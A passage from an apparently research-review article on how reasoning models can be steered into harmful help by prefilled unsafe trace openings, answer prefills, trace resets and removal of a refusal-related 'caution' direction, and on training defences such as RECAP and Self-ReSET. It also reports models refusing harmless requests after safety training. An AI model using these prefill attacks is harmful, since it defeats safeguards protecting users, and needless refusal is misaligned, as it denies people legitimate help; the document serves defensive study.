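which is 0 when all eight agree and would average 0.875 if each answer were a coin flip. With only the first 20% of the trace fixed, the average was below 0.2 for every model. A single dissenting answer among eight gives 0.44, so in more than half of the cases all eight must have agreed.

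This measure can't show whether the opening or the request decided the outcome. Suppose all eight traces for one request always lead to refusal, while for another request four always lead to refusal and four always lead to compliance. Both requests score zero, but the opening matters only for the second. A tester should also compare the refusal rates of different traces for the same request, much as Yamaguchi and colleagues did.

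Text that looks like a change of mind usually doesn't significantly change how often the model refuses. Ri and colleagues had three large commercial models label each sentence of the reasoning traces as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. They then sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. For 71% to 92% of the switches, the refusal rate did not change significantly. When it did, it moved in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time, so real deliberation does happen, but rarely.

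Ri and colleagues tested nine existing safety interventions, three that insert safety reminders into the trace and six that retrain the model. Refusals of harmless requests rose in 32 of the 36 combinations of method and model, though sometimes only slightly. For example, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on safety reasoning it had generated itself cut its compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. The clearest exception was fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on about 1,000 curated safety traces, which cut its refusals of harmless requests from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its compliance with harmful ones from 26.5% to 71.7%.

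It is less certain that the decision comes before the reasoning. *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* reports that the model decides during the reasoning, at least for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A direction in the hidden states, meaning a pattern of numbers that can be added or removed, predicted during the reasoning whether the model would refuse. It was named the "caution" direction because it went with cautious wording. Removing it made the model comply with more harmful requests, and changing the hidden states of the reasoning tokens alone was enough to control the answer. This is stronger evidence than a probe's prediction because the researchers changed the hidden states and observed the effect, but it comes from a single small model.

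Both findings can be right. Prediction from the first token is good but imperfect, and it shows only that the hidden state contains information about the outcome. The reasoning could still cause the outcome.

A prefill can make a model comply with a request even when the model's activations already encode that the request is harmful. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied small chat models without a reasoning stage. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a prefill of a few agreeable words cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe on the last token of the request rated the requests that the model now answered just as harmful as those it had refused. The prefill comes after that token, so it couldn't have changed the rating.

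To test for early commitment, a tester can train a probe on the first reasoning token of ordinary runs to predict whether the model will refuse, then insert an unsafe opening after that token. If the probe predicts refusal and the model complies, the opening has overridden the earlier signal. The test with cut traces needs only the ability to prefill, and the tester can run it on openings the model didn't write as well as on its own.

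### Judging safety only at the answer

Zhou and colleagues argue that models distinguish harmful from harmless requests mainly when they start the final answer, and much less when they start to reason. This would explain why an unsafe opening often leads to a harmful trace but a safe answer.

They computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states of pairs of requests at every layer, once just before the first token of the reasoning and once just before the first token of the answer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Pairs of the same kind, both harmless or both harmful, gave a baseline, and mixed pairs showed how well the model separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In the deeper layers of the distilled Llama, the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen and gpt-oss-20b, the mixed pairs were much less similar at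 the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues think the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. That is plausible, but they did not compare models that differ only in what the training rewarded, so the evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for its cause. The gap also doesn't predict which models are vulnerable, since it appears in gpt-oss-20b, whose traces remained almost entirely safe after an unsafe opening on StrongREJECT. gpt-oss-120b gave harmful help far more often when testers emptied its trace and wrote the opening of its answer than when they wrote the opening of its trace, which suggests that its reasoning contributes much to its safety.

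This result may be compatible with that of Ri and colleagues, who could predict refusal from the first reasoning token in gpt-oss-20b and other models. Cosine similarity compares whole hidden states, while a probe can find one small component that predicts refusal. Suppose two hidden states differ only in the sign of a component that holds 1% of their squared length. Their cosine similarity is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so they look almost identical, yet a probe that reads this component can tell them apart every time. The information may therefore be present when the model starts to reason but have little weight until it answers.

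A tester checking this in another model should therefore run both measurements at both moments. The text before the answer also has to be the same for every request, for example an empty trace. Otherwise, the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests will differ simply because the reasoning before the answer differs. Without access to hidden states, the best substitute is to score the trace and the answer separately after an unsafe opening. If the trace gets much worse and the answer hardly changes, the result fits the explanation, and a training reward that covers the reasoning is worth trying.

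### Finishing the sentence

Brůna and colleagues suggest a fourth explanation, that an unfinished opening makes the model complete it, while a finished passage leaves it free to refuse. This explanation doesn't require any judgement by the model, and it fits their finding that inserted reasoning had no effect without an answer opening.

But their design can't isolate the cause, because each answer opening differed from the inserted reasoning in three ways. The opening was unfinished, it was in the answer instead of the trace, and it addressed the user and agreed to help. The experiments varied whether reasoning was inserted and which answer opening followed it, but never whether a given text was finished.

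One of their own results counts against grammar as the main factor. The stock opening breaks off mid-phrase, so something has to follow it, while the opening that names the task needs only a full stop to be a complete sentence. If an unfinished sentence compelled the model to help, the stock opening should have worked better, but on DeepSeek V4 Flash it succeeded only about a third as often. Committing the model to a specific task seems to matter more. An unfinished opening also doesn't always make the model comply. In one of their published examples, DeepSeek follows an opening that announces a guide with a flat refusal.

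The explanation is also incomplete. An unfinished sentence can force only its own completion, and the model is free to stop once that sentence ends. In the example of the book club's assistant, that is too late, because the first completed sentence names the culprit. But a harmful request usually takes many sentences to answer, and a model that stopped after the first would reveal little, so something else must keep the model going.

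Kwon's experiments suggest that a prefill influences a model mostly through ordinary text continuation, in which a reply that has begun one way carries on that way. Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill, so the model could not draw directly on the prefill's tokens when computing that part. This brought back some refusals, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other text did not. Kwon then repeated the experiment on a base model, which has no refusals for the prefill to suppress, and still found an effect. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25% of replies when attention to the prefill was blocked, and remained at 64% when attention to other text was blocked.

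This influence is concentrated near the start. Kwon added the internal pattern associated with harmful requests back into the hidden states, over a stretch covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding it to the first half restored refusal in 42% of cases, the same as adding it to the whole stretch. Adding it to the second half at double strength restored refusal in only 6%. Copying in the model's own hidden states from a refusal brought refusals back to 74%. So the model could still refuse after the prefill if its hidden states were changed in the right way early enough.

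Kwon's models had no reasoning stage, and most of the detailed experiments used a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. A trace of several thousand tokens may give a model more chances to stop following the tampered text than an 18-token reply does.

To separate the effect of sentence completion from other causes, a tester can insert finished and unfinished versions of the same text in both the trace and the answer. With an open-weight model, the tester can also add up the probability of the tokens that would begin a refusal or a change of direction, right after the inserted text and again at the end of each later sentence. If Brůna and colleagues are right, this probability should be low after an unfinished opening and recover at the first full stop. If it stays low for several sentences, the model is following the direction of the text, and ending the inserted text with a full stop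 would not protect it.

### Whether early commitment rules out recovery

Other training might teach a model to recover from a bad start, even if the first fifth of a trace determines the outcome in the models Ri and colleagues tested. They measured how those models behave after the training the models had already received, and they don't know where in training the early commitment arises.

Their own results show that training can change this early signal. Two methods that fine-tune on reasoning from other sources lowered the first-token probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average, while two that use the model's own reasoning left it about the same. A weaker signal isn't necessarily an improvement, since the model may only have become less predictable. The rare switches that did change the answer also matter, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces.

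Ordinary training rarely has a model continue from an unsafe opening in its reasoning. Recovery training inserts such openings and rewards the model for reaching a safe answer anyway. Models trained this way give safer answers after unsafe openings.

A model successfully trained to recover from unsafe openings might look just as committed as before on Ri and colleagues' measure. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in eight out of eight answers after its own opening and in none out of eight after an unsafe one. The disagreement among answers is zero in both cases. If training raises the second figure to eight out of eight, the disagreement is still zero, even though the model has learned to recover and the request now decides the outcome instead of the opening.

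The test for recovery is therefore whether a model answers the same request consistently after different reasoning openings. It should include harmless requests with overcautious openings, because most of the interventions Ri and colleagues tried made models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

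## Training a model to recover from an unsafe start

Ordinary safety training gives a reasoning model some resistance to tampered reasoning, even though the training includes no examples of it. Peng and colleagues measured this resistance before testing their own method. They trained copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in several standard ways, then scored each copy's final answers to the 313 StrongREJECT requests. They did this once with the model writing its whole reasoning trace and once with the trace beginning with unsafe text from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model.

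| Training | Safety score, own trace | Safety score, unsafe opening | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.83 | 45.05 | 12.8 |
| SafeChain | 68.05 | 60.38 | 7.7 |
| STAR-1 | 77.00 | 59.42 | 17.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer rewarded | 96.81 | 79.23 | 17.6 |

All three kinds of training raised the model's safety scores both with and without the unsafe opening, but only SafeChain reduced the drop that the opening caused. After reinforcement learning, the most effective of the three, the model answered about 10 of the 313 requests unsafely when it wrote its own trace and about 65 when it continued from the unsafe opening.

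### Training on written safety reasoning

SafeChain and STAR-1 are sets of example responses with reasoning traces, made for supervised fine-tuning. The best-known method of this kind is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI describes in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system message, collects the model's responses to test requests, and removes the policy from the resulting examples. The reasoning traces still cite the policy, so fine-tuning on them teaches the model the policy and how to reason about it. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the policies.

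Earlier methods used written policies only to label answers as good or bad, and the trained model had to infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI reported that o1, which was trained with the newer method, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of safety reasoning built without any written policy. The researchers took 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics, and had a 70-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model answer each one five times. They kept an instruction only if a judge model rated all five responses safe, then picked one response at random, which left 40,000 examples. This filter selects for requests that the DeepSeek model already handled reliably, so the data probably contain few cases where reasoning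 goes wrong and then recovers.

In their own tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's safety score on StrongREJECT rose modestly, from 46.6% to 62.3%, and its coding ability held steady. Fine-tuning on the same instructions with GPT-3.5 answers that contained no reasoning raised the score to 98.1% but cut the model's accuracy on one coding benchmark from 40.4% to 17.4%.

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller and more selective dataset. The team gathered about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources, cut them to 41,000 by removing near-duplicates, and wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1 then reasoned about each instruction with the matching policy in its prompt. GPT-4o graded the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 received full marks on all three. The team reduced these to 1,000 while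 keeping the categories and sources balanced. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on them took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

The reasoning traces matter most for small models. When trained on the answers alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average safety score of 54.1%, compared with 90.3% when the examples included the reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 89.5% and 94.6%. Training on harmful requests alone also made models refuse harmless ones. Adding 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones raised the share of harmless requests that two models answered from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered their average safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%.

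For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Wang, Tu and colleagues report a score of 100% on StrongREJECT, while Peng and colleagues got 77.00% after training the same model on the same data. Their scores for the untrained model were close, at 59.1% and 57.83%. Wang, Tu and colleagues judged responses with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o. *Self-ReSET*, which also used a version of Llama Guard, reports 99.8% for STAR-1. The judge is therefore the most likely cause of the gap, although the groups may also have trained the model differently.

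The measured benefit of supervised fine-tuning depends on the model being trained as well as on the judge. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found that fine-tuning on STAR-1 raised average safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.39 for a distilled DeepSeek model but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny. They attribute this to the data, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote and which may therefore suit models derived from it. If they are right, STAR-1 should have suited Peng and colleagues' distilled models, yet those models still followed unsafe openings after training on it.

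Fine-tuning can also leave much of the original model's behaviour in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, fine-tuned six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning from other models, and sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many requests that had received an unsafe response when sampled once, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The unsafe responses also produced hidden states closer to those of the model before fine-tuning than the safe ones did. When they picked the response least like the original model's, attack success rates fell by 28% to 35% on average across three sets of requests, though general ability also declined somewhat. The selection still helped after further reinforcement learning. An unsafe opening may work partly by bringing out this leftover behaviour, though the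 paper's main tests didn't involve prefills.

A simpler explanation, which also applies to ordinary refusal training, is that every training example has a safe start, so the model is never trained to continue from an unsafe one.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Peng and colleagues' main comparison was DAPO, a version of reinforcement learning that samples 16 of the model's own responses to each request and has a reward model score the final answers. It then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored above the group's average and lowers it for the rest. Nobody has to write examples of good reasoning, because the score depends only on the final answer.

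Reinforcement learning worked much better than supervised fine-tuning when both used the same 5,000 requests. The Llama model scored 96.81% on StrongREJECT after reinforcement learning and 73.48% after fine-tuning. With unsafe openings, the scores were 79.23% and 57.51%. Jia and colleagues also got better results from reinforcement learning than from fine-tuning when they trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on STAR-1, with gains in both safety and competition mathematics.

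But as training makes unsafe starts rarer, the model gets less practice at recovering from them. Suppose 3% of its traces on harmful requests still turn unsafe near the start. Then only about 39% of groups of 16 responses will contain an unsafe start, and few will contain more than one. An attacker who writes an unsafe opening of the trace puts the model in this situation on every request.

### Putting the unsafe start into training

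One remedy is to train the model on unsafe starts followed by a recovery. In 2024, Qi and colleagues did this with "safety recovery examples", each made up of a harmful request, the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples made its predictions differ more from the base model's at later tokens of a harmful answer, where ordinary safety training had changed them little. That model had no reasoning stage, and someone else had supplied the refusals it was trained on.

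Peng and colleagues apply the idea to reasoning traces and let the model work out for itself how to recover. Their method, RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), changes the inputs to reinforcement learning and leaves the rest of the procedure almost unchanged.

For a harmful request, they start the trace with the first 500 words of one by a weakly protected model, the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen. For a harmless request, they use an overcautious opening from a copy of the same model fine-tuned only on STAR-1's harmful requests. About half the safety requests get such an opening, and the model answers the other half from scratch.

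The model then continues from the opening, and a reward model scores only the final answer. Following the opening earns a low reward in both cases, either for harmful help or for a needless refusal. In one example, the inserted text says that a question about stopping a Python process is unsafe and that the model should refuse. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning refuses, while the model trained with RECAP moves from refusing to offering alternatives and finally explains how to stop the process.

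Training uses three reward signals. IBM's Granite Guardian scores the safety of answers to harmful requests on a continuous scale. For harmless requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores refusals 0, compliance 1 and unclear cases 0.5. For mathematics problems, which never get a prefill, correct answers earn a reward.

### Which tokens the training changes

RECAP keeps DAPO's objective but starts counting after the inserted text. Let $o_1, \dots, o_G$ be the group of $G$ responses to request $x$, each including the prefill, and let $R_i$ be the reward of response $o_i$. The objective to maximise is

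$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}(|o_i|-t_0+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=t_0}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(r_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right]$$

with

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

The ratio $r_{i,t}$ compares the probability that the model being trained gives to a token with the probability that it had when it sampled the response. The advantage $\hat A_i$ measures how far a response's reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. The starting point $t_0$ is 1 for an ordinary request, and for a prefilled one it is

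$$t_0=\ell_{\text{pre}}+1,$$

where $\ell_{\text{pre}}$ is the length of the prefill. Peng and colleagues give that length in words, whereas $t$ counts tokens, so an implementation has to use the number of tokens that the 500 words become.

In this example, the book club's assistant now writes a trace before answering. A member asks who the culprit is, and the trace begins with 500 inserted tokens of argument that the member plainly wants the name. The group has four responses instead of 16, and all the figures are invented.

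| Response | What the model writes after the opening | Final answer | Reward | Advantage | Tokens trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points out that the name would spoil the book | Declines | 0.9 | +0.90 | 501 to 900 |
| 2 | Names the culprit and explains the clues | Declines | 0.9 | +0.90 | 501 to 800 |
| 3 | Wavers | Narrows it to two suspects | 0.5 | −0.30 | 501 to 1,000 |
| 4 | Names the culprit | Names the culprit | 0.1 | −1.51 | 501 to 700 |

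The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.33, which gives the advantages in the table. Training raises the probability of every token from position 501 onwards in responses 1 and 2, lowers it slightly in response 3, and lowers it strongly in response 4. It does not directly change the probabilities of the 500 inserted tokens.

An answer-only reward is the same for response 2 as for response 1, although response 2's trace reveals the secret. Zhou and colleagues set out to fix this weakness by rewarding the trace as well.

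The clipping limits how far one update can go. If the word "But", which opens a change of direction, had a probability of 0.05 when the model wrote response 1, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.05 × 1.28, or 0.064. Ten updates at that limit would raise it to 0.59, so recovery can become the usual outcome fairly quickly if the model happens to recover often enough at first.

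Training on the prefilled tokens would not teach the model to write unsafe openings, at least until clipping sets in. All four responses share those tokens and the advantages add up to zero, so the upward and downward pushes on them cancel. Leaving them out has a clearer benefit in the division by length. The sum is divided by the 1,400 tokens that the model wrote. Counting the prefill four times would raise the divisor to 3,400 and shrink every useful push by more than half.

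The method also discards a group if every response earns zero or if every response does well, since neither case shows the model what to prefer. With a yes-or-no reward, the model must therefore already recover some of the time in order to learn. If it recovers in 5% of responses, a group of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one recovery, but at 1% the chance is only 15%. The untrained Llama model answered safely after 45% of unsafe openings, so it had many recoveries to learn from. Openings that nearly always lead to an unsafe answer would teach a model much less, unless the reward is graded finely enough to favour partial recoveries.

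### Results on two models

Peng and colleagues trained the Llama model and the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen with one pass each through 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The table compares the trained models with the same models before this training and with versions trained on the same data using DAPO. The first four rows give safety scores, the next two give the share of harmless requests answered helpfully, and the last three give accuracy in mathematics.

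| Test | Llama 8B, untrained | DAPO | RECAP | Qwen 14B, untrained | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, unsafe opening | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 49.20 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| StrongREJECT | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 68.69 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 34.40 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| FORTRESS, harmful | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 57.91 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| XSTest | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.00 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
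| FORTRESS, harmless | 90.00 | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 95.00 | 97.60 |
| MATH500 | 81.00 | 82.20 | 83.60 | 86.40 | 88.80 | 90.00 |
| GSM8K | 90.32 | 93.71 | 93.72 | 95.20 | 97.19 | 97.77 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.00 | 66.67 | 70.00 | 86.67 | 86.67 | 86.67 |

After training, the Llama model failed on about four requests with unsafe openings, down from about 65. The test openings came from a different model than the training openings, so recognising one model's writing can't explain the improvement.

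The paper reports a 12.3% gain on directly harmful requests, which averages a relative gain over DAPO of about 23% with unsafe openings and 1.5% without them. Without unsafe openings, the Qwen model showed no gain because DAPO had already reached 99%.

The gains on jailbreaks are more surprising, because these tests contain no prefills. RECAP beat DAPO by 12 to 18 points on WildJailbreak and the harmful half of FORTRESS, which consists of 500 attack prompts written by experts. Peng and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak pushes the model into unsafe reasoning much as a prefill does, so practice at recovering from prefills also helps against jailbreaks. The course of training fits this explanation. On ordinary requests, DAPO was ahead at first and then levelled off, while RECAP kept improving and overtook it.

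RECAP's effect on over-refusal depends on the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the Llama model refuse many more harmless requests, but with RECAP it refused slightly fewer than before training. The Qwen model had little over-refusal to fix. RECAP is better described as preventing a common side effect of safety training than as making models more helpful.

Training with RECAP did not reduce mathematical performance. Over three training runs with different random seeds, the Llama model scored 84.3% on MATH500 with RECAP and 83.1% with DAPO, compared with 81.1% before this training. Three-fifths of the training data were mathematics problems, which probably explains most of the improvement. The differences between RECAP and DAPO are about as large as the variation between runs. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

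Peng and colleagues also checked whether training the model to recover made its responses longer. The average response lengths on the nine tests added up to only 3% more tokens for the RECAP version of the Qwen model than for the DAPO version. On plain StrongREJECT requests, the RECAP version wrote about 50% more tokens. Most of the increase was in the answers, which averaged 292 tokens, compared with 149 for the DAPO version.

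GPT-4o judged that 83.4% of the RECAP model's traces after an unsafe opening contained passages where the model revised a claim or recognised that something was unsafe, compared with 59.7% for DAPO. On WildJailbreak the figures were 74.2% and 43.9%. This is consistent with the model learning to reconsider. But Ri and colleagues showed that apparent changes of mind often leave the chance of refusal unchanged, and Peng and colleagues did not measure whether these passages changed the outcome.

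RECAP still outperformed ordinary training when the algorithm or reward changed. With GRPO, the simpler algorithm on which DAPO is based, RECAP scored 98.72% with unsafe openings and ordinary training scored 79.23%. With a yes-or-no safety reward instead of the continuous one, RECAP scored 96.49% and ordinary training scored 84.66%. The yes-or-no reward lowered RECAP's score more on jailbreaks, from 88.75% to 82.15% on WildJailbreak.

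### How much to prefill, and with what

To find out which choices mattered, Peng and colleagues trained the Llama model repeatedly on the 2,000 safety requests alone, inserting openings only for the harmful ones. The table gives safety scores for the first two tests and helpfulness scores for XSTest.

| Training setting | StrongREJECT, unsafe opening | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefills | 87.54 | 69.15 | 90.40 |
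| A quarter of harmful requests prefilled | 95.21 | 67.15 | 96.00 |
| Half | 96.46 | 79.25 | 92.00 |
| Three-quarters | 96.81 | 85.79 | 91.16 |
| All | 97.44 | 80.40 | 89.80 |
| 100-word prefills | 92.97 | 73.85 | 92.40 |
| 300 words | 96.81 | 79.45 | 92.00 |
| 500 words | 98.39 | 83.71 | 91.20 |
| 700 words | 97.12 | 80.55 | 86.80 |

The final training setup prefilled half the requests with 500 words. The model resisted jailbreaks less well when every request was prefilled than when three-quarters were. The proposed explanation is that a model that always starts from someone else's text gets no practice at starting well by itself. Lengthening the prefill up to 500 words gave the model more to recover from, but beyond that it became less helpful.

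Prefilling half is a compromise. Prefilling three-quarters gave better protection against jailbreaks, but helpfulness on the harmless part of FORTRESS was 90.40%, compared with 94.13% at half. A developer who worries more about attacks than about needless refusals could reasonably choose the higher share.

Small differences in this table mean little, since the rows for "half" and "500 words" appear to describe the same configuration, yet their WildJailbreak scores differ by 4.5 points. For unsafe openings, the jump from no prefills to some is much larger than that, but most differences between neighbouring settings are not.

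The source of the openings had by far the largest effect. To compare sources, Peng and colleagues took harmful requests from STAR-1, which come with safe reasoning traces, and inserted either those traces or unsafe ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Openings in training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, unsafe opening | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 98.05 | 96.81 | 89.50 | 91.55 |
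| None | 97.44 | 82.42 | 63.40 | 92.00 |
| Safe | 71.88 | 57.83 | 33.85 | 96.60 |

Training with safe openings produced a much less safe model than training without openings. After a safe opening, nearly every continuation ends in a safe answer and earns a high reward. The responses in a group then barely differ, so there is little to reinforce, and the method discards groups in which all of them do well. The model doesn't learn to imitate the opening either, because training skips the inserted tokens. Half of its safety training therefore teaches it little, and on WildJailbreak it finished only about nine points above the untrained model.

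A developer who has good safety reasoning should therefore use it for supervised fine-tuning, where the model does learn to imitate it, rather than in prefills. The result also supports Peng and colleagues' broader claim that the benefit comes from having to change course. The 96.81% for unsafe openings comes from a slightly easier test than the main one, because the same small model supplied the openings for both training and testing.

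### Attacks on the recovery itself

Peng and colleagues used StrongREJECT to test two attacks that might defeat a model trained to recover from an unsafe start. The first replaces the whole reasoning trace, so the model has no chance to recover. The second repeatedly resets the trace, undoing any recovery the model has made.

| Attack | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace replaced, Llama 8B | 70.29 | 98.08 |
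| Whole trace replaced, Qwen 14B | 73.48 | 96.49 |
| One unsafe opening | 79.23 | 98.72 |
| Opening, then one reset | 70.29 | 98.08 |
| Opening, then two resets (three rounds) | 69.65 | 97.44 |

Replacing the trace is the more informative test because the model goes straight from a complete unsafe trace to its answer, so reflection in the trace can't explain the 98.08% result. RECAP must also have made the answer less dependent on the preceding reasoning, even though the model always wrote the rest of the trace itself during training.

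The resets increased the RECAP model's failures from four requests to eight, while the DAPO model failed on about 95 requests by the third round. Peng and colleagues used the same fixed sentence for every reset.

They describe these attacks as adaptive, or designed to defeat this particular defence. The placement of the text is tailored to the defence, but its content is much less so. The openings still came from a small model with no exposure to the defence, and each request was tested against only one version of each attack. An attacker with the trained model's weights could read its recoveries and write an opening that imitates one, raising the safety concern and then dismissing it. Openings tailored in a similar way defeated gpt-oss-120b, which had mostly resisted generic ones. The 98.08% result does not show how RECAP would hold up against such openings.

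If a model fails 1.3% of the time after an unsafe opening, 115 tries at each request could break anywhere from about 1% to 78% of requests, depending on how evenly the failures are spread across requests. A developer should test with repeated tries before citing the 1.3% figure as evidence that the model can resist an attacker who keeps trying.

Peng and colleagues also left out the attack that worked best on gpt-oss-120b, which empties the trace and writes the first words of the answer. Training on bad traces might not help there, because the answer the user reads already begins by agreeing. RECAP also trains on overcautious openings for harmless requests, but the scores for harmless requests come from tests without any prefill. The quantitative evidence therefore covers recovery from unsafe openings but not from overcautious ones.

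Both models tested are small by current standards and began with weak protection. A large model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests has less to gain on ordinary ones, and the experiments don't show whether training it to recover from unsafe openings would help it as much under attack.

GPT-4o also assigned the safety scores, and the paper reports no human check of its accuracy. The scores are more credible because a different model, Granite Guardian, supplied the safety reward during training, so the trained model can't have raised its scores just by learning GPT-4o's quirks.

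The openings in these tests were also plainly unsafe and came from outside the models. *Self-ReSET* reproduced RECAP and started the trained models from their own unsafe reasoning, produced under jailbreaks. Their safety scores were far lower, between 14.5% and 72.4%.

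## Training on the model's own failures and rewarding the reasoning

RECAP teaches a model to recover from unsafe reasoning by starting its reasoning trace with unsafe text from a weaker model and rewarding a safe final answer. Two later methods keep most of that procedure and change one part each. Self-ReSET, published in May 2026, replaces the weaker model's text with unsafe reasoning that the model itself produced during training, on the grounds that another model's mistakes may be very different from its own. SARA, published in September 2026, bases the reward on the trace as well as the answer.

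### How often models recover from their own unsafe reasoning

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak requests to four open-weight models, including Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, and scored each trace and answer for harm. Most traces stayed safe. When a trace turned harmful, the answer was usually harmful too, and answers tended to be less safe when the traces were more harmful.

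Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that after unsafe openings, harmful traces often ended in safe answers. Differences between the requests may explain part of the gap. Some WildJailbreak requests disguise the harm, so a model that has begun to help may not have noticed anything to refuse, while StrongREJECT requests are plainly harmful. Even on StrongREJECT, a weakly protected model recovers less than half the time. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) sampled untampered responses from the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen. Both the trace and the answer were unsafe in 52.1% of them, and only the trace was unsafe in 25.2%, so the model recovered from about a third of its own unsafe traces.

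So models do go wrong when following reasoning they wrote themselves. Only a direct comparison of training methods can show whether training on openings they didn't write prepares them poorly for this.

### How Self-ReSET collects mistakes

Self-ReSET runs alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, in a loop:

1. The model answers a batch of 64 requests, 16 times each.
2. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, reads each finished trace and labels every token by whether the text up to that point is safe.
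3. If two tokens in a row get an unsafe label, the software cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the request together with the text up to the cut.
4. The store, called a replay buffer, holds 256 of these prefixes. Once it is full, each new prefix pushes out the oldest.
5. The next batches come from the buffer. The model continues each stored prefix 16 times, and goes back to fresh requests only when the buffer is empty.
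6. A harmful request earns a reward of 1 for a safe answer, and a harmless request earns 1 for a safe answer that does not refuse. Everything else earns 0.

The update rule is DAPO, as in RECAP. The buffer never stores traces that began from a stored prefix, which prevents mistakes from compounding. It discards its oldest prefixes so that the rest stay close to the model's current mistakes.

The main benefit is that one failure becomes 16 attempts at recovery, even late in training, when unsafe starts have become rare.

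In Self-ReSET, the amount of recovery practice depends on how often the model fails. A batch of fresh requests produces 1,024 traces, about half of them for harmful requests. If 30% of those 512 turn unsafe, the batch yields about 154 prefixes, enough for more than two batches of recovery practice if each prefix is used once. If only 3% turn unsafe, it yields about 15. RECAP, by contrast, inserts openings into half the safety requests throughout training. Self-ReSET wastes less effort, but an attacker who can write to the trace can still insert unsafe text after the model stops producing it.

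The method also depends on the guard's accuracy. *Self-ReSET* tests the guard on 2,935 cut-off traces, treating GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. GPT-4o agreed with 94.2% of the guard's unsafe verdicts, which the paper presents as evidence that false alarms are rare. But nearly nine in ten of the 2,935 traces were unsafe, so a guard that flagged traces at random would score almost as well. The published counts imply that the guard missed about 35% of the unsafe traces and flagged about 30% of the safe ones. False alarms do little harm, since the model just practises continuing a safe trace. Misses matter more because the model gets no practice with the mistakes the guard doesn't detect, which are likely to be the subtle ones.

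### Self-ReSET against RECAP

The researchers trained three models on 3,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless, and compared the results with DAPO and with their own reproduction of RECAP, whose code was not public. The first two score columns below give the share of safe answers to jailbreak prompts, and the third gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | XSTest |
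|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | DAPO | 70.5 | 66.4 | 95.2 |
| | RECAP | 74.9 | 69.5 | 94.0 |
| | Self-ReSET | 91.3 | 82.4 | 96.4 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | DAPO | 87.8 | 74.2 | 91.2 |
| | RECAP | 93.0 | 81.5 | 94.4 |
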